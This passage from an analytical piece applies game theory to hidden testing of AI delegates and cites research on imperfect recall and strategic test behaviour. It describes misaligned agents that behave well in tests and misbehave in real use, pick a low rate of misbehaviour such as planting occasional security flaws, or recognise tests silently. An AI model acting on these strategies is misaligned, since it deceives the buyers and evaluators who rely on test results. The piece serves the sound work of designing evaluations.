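which is highest when *p* is 1/4. The test therefore catches the agent a quarter of the time and also leads it to invest three quarters of the time. If the agent could recognise the simulation, it would invest there, steal afterwards and get 3. With two hidden tests instead of one, the agent would do best never to steal.

Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024), in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, study a harder case, in which a misaligned agent would rather not be hired than behave well. It gets *R* for behaving badly in the real task, loses 1 for behaving well there, and gets nothing if the buyer rejects it. The buyer hires only agents that behave well in all *N* tests. The agent remembers none of them, so it behaves well with the same probability γ every time. It chooses γ to maximise

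γ*ᴺ*[(1 − γ)*R* − γ],

which gives γ = *N*/(*N* + 1) × *R*/(*R* + 1). The table shows the result for *R* = 4.

| Number of hidden tests | Chance that a misaligned agent behaves well in each task | Chance that it passes every test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 5 | 67% | 13% |
| 20 | 76% | 0.4% |

More tests make a misaligned agent behave better, which Chen and colleagues call the *disciplining effect*. But it never behaves well more than 80% of the time, because above that rate, being hired would leave it worse off. A long series of tests therefore also has a *screening effect*, since the misaligned agent almost certainly misbehaves at least once and the buyer rejects it, while an aligned agent always passes.

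Sometimes the buyer would rather hire the misaligned agent and use tests to keep it disciplined. If good behaviour is worth 1 to the buyer and bad behaviour −1, an agent that behaves well 80% of the time is worth 0.6 per task. The buyer can set a pass mark slightly below 80% over many tests, and a misaligned agent will behave well just often enough to pass.

This works only if the buyer can commit to the pass mark. A buyer who expected good behaviour would want to hire the agent whatever the test results, and the agent would then have no reason to behave well. Chen and colleagues show that, without commitment, the buyer can do no better than hiring only aligned agents, but can still achieve or approach that result with enough tests.

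If the buyer can't commit to a testing plan, it's essential that the agent can't remember its tests. A buyer could choose the number of tests at random so that an agent with memory wouldn't know when they end. But at some point a misaligned agent would be certain to misbehave, and the plan might require the buyer to hire it then. A buyer who wasn't already confident in the agent would back out. Chen and colleagues prove that without commitment, testing an agent that remembers is worthless, at least when the number of tests has an upper limit.

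### When hidden tests fail

The theory applies only if the buyer can simulate the task convincingly and judge the result accurately, and if the agent cares only about what happens in the real task. A simulated scanner lease has an advantage over an audit because the buyer invents the offers and so knows which one is best. But the model's lack of memory doesn't help if the vendor can recognise the test and change the delegate's instructions.

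The agent may notice clues about whether a task is real. Chen and colleagues find that screening still works with enough tests if every clue the agent might see in real use also appears in tests with some minimum probability. If a clue appears only in real use, a misaligned agent may be able to behave well until it sees that clue. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) explain in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* that tests can then reveal nothing, however many the buyer runs. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) add in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* that when there are several kinds of task, an agent may behave well in one kind because it hopes to misbehave in another.

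Even when an AI can't distinguish tests from real tasks, the results can mislead a buyer who ignores its ability to choose how often to misbehave. Kovařík and colleagues consider a coding assistant that has passed 1,000 tests and will now do 10,000 real tasks. Before the tests, it is equally likely to be aligned or misaligned. If a misaligned assistant always planted security flaws in 1% of tasks, a clean record would leave less than a 1 in 20,000 chance that it was misaligned. But if it can choose its rate of misbehaviour and gains nothing from behaving well, it will plant flaws in about one in 1,000 tasks. It then has a 37% chance of passing every test, and if it passes, it will plant about ten flaws in the real tasks. By Bayes' rule, a clean record in this case leaves a 27% chance that the assistant is misaligned.

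Current models don't meet the theory's strictest condition, since they can often tell tests from real use when asked. Li and colleagues found that, on some collections of tests, three leading models gave an average probability above 0.83 that they were being tested. Tests of high-stakes work are especially hard to disguise because, as *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out, a model could reasonably suspect a test when given a task that nobody yet trusts models to do. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) notes that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so a buyer can't rule out suspicion by reading the model's answers.

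### Hiring a less skilled delegate or none

An unskilled but loyal delegate is worth 60 and costs at least 10, so hiring one leaves the practice with at most 50, which it could get by acting alone. If the unskilled delegate might be disloyal, acting alone is better. The earlier thresholds for preferring a visibly unskilled delegate therefore matter only to a buyer with a worse alternative. At *r* = 0, for example, a buyer who hires an unskilled delegate for 10 is left with 42.5 on average, which is worthwhile if the buyer would get only 30 alone.

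Acting alone can also be better than delegating to someone with more information. In one of Herrmann and colleagues' examples, Alice can open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability. Opening it gains her 2 on average. Bob knows one value that the box does not contain. If he shared her interests, letting him decide would be worth 2.33 to her. But his values for the three outcomes are either all 4 higher than hers or all 3 lower, with equal probability, so letting him decide is worth only 1.92 to her.

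A delegate may also have access to deals the buyer can't get alone. In another example, Alice can choose whether to open a box drawn at random from three, which is worth 0.67 to her on average. Bob's box is worth 1.9 because it comes from a set of five that includes two better ones. Herrmann and colleagues note that Alice would still gain if Bob charged her less than the difference, about 1.2. A practice that limited its delegate to lessors it already knew would give up this kind of gain.

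### Choosing by correlation and possible loss

A test before hiring resembles a limit that keeps all of the gain and removes part of the loss. Suppose testing costs the buyer 3, never fails a loyal delegate and catches 60% of skilled-disloyal ones, in which case the buyer acts alone. If a disloyal delegate with full authority would cost the buyer *L* compared with acting alone, testing and then giving full authority gains

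30*q* − 0.4*L*(1 − *q*) − 3.

The next table compares this option with the others. As before, the limit means that the practice negotiates its own maintenance terms. We assume that any increase in *L* comes from those terms, so the possible loss under the limit stays at 2.

| Possible loss, *L* | Act alone | Limit authority | Test, then give full authority | Give full authority without a test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
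| 10 | *r* below −0.82 | −0.82 to −0.17 | −0.17 to 0 | Above 0 |
| 30 | *r* below −0.82 | −0.82 to +0.30 | +0.30 to +0.67 | Above +0.67 |
| 70 | *r* below −0.82 | −0.82 to +0.61 | +0.61 to +0.86 | Above +0.86 |

Testing is useful only if it catches enough disloyal delegates. If skilled-disloyal delegates recognise 80% of tests and behave well in them, as in the earlier example, a test catches only 12% of these delegates and is never worth its cost of 3 in this table. The buyer should then switch directly from limited to full authority when *r* reaches −0.11, +0.47 or +0.74, depending on the loss.

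A buyer facing a possible loss of 70 doesn't need a precise estimate of *r*. Limiting authority is the best choice for any *r* between −0.4 and +0.4, the range that contained most of the estimates from AI models. With a possible loss of 10, the best choice changes twice within that range, but a wrong choice also does less harm.

To use these thresholds, the buyer has to estimate what share of skilled delegates are loyal, how well the buyer would do acting alone, and how often tests catch disloyal delegates. The buyer also has to know which parts of the job a disloyal delegate could exploit. If the delegate could do all its damage during the search, by hiding the cheapest lessor, taking the maintenance terms away from it would cost the practice 10 if the delegate was loyal and save nothing if it was disloyal.
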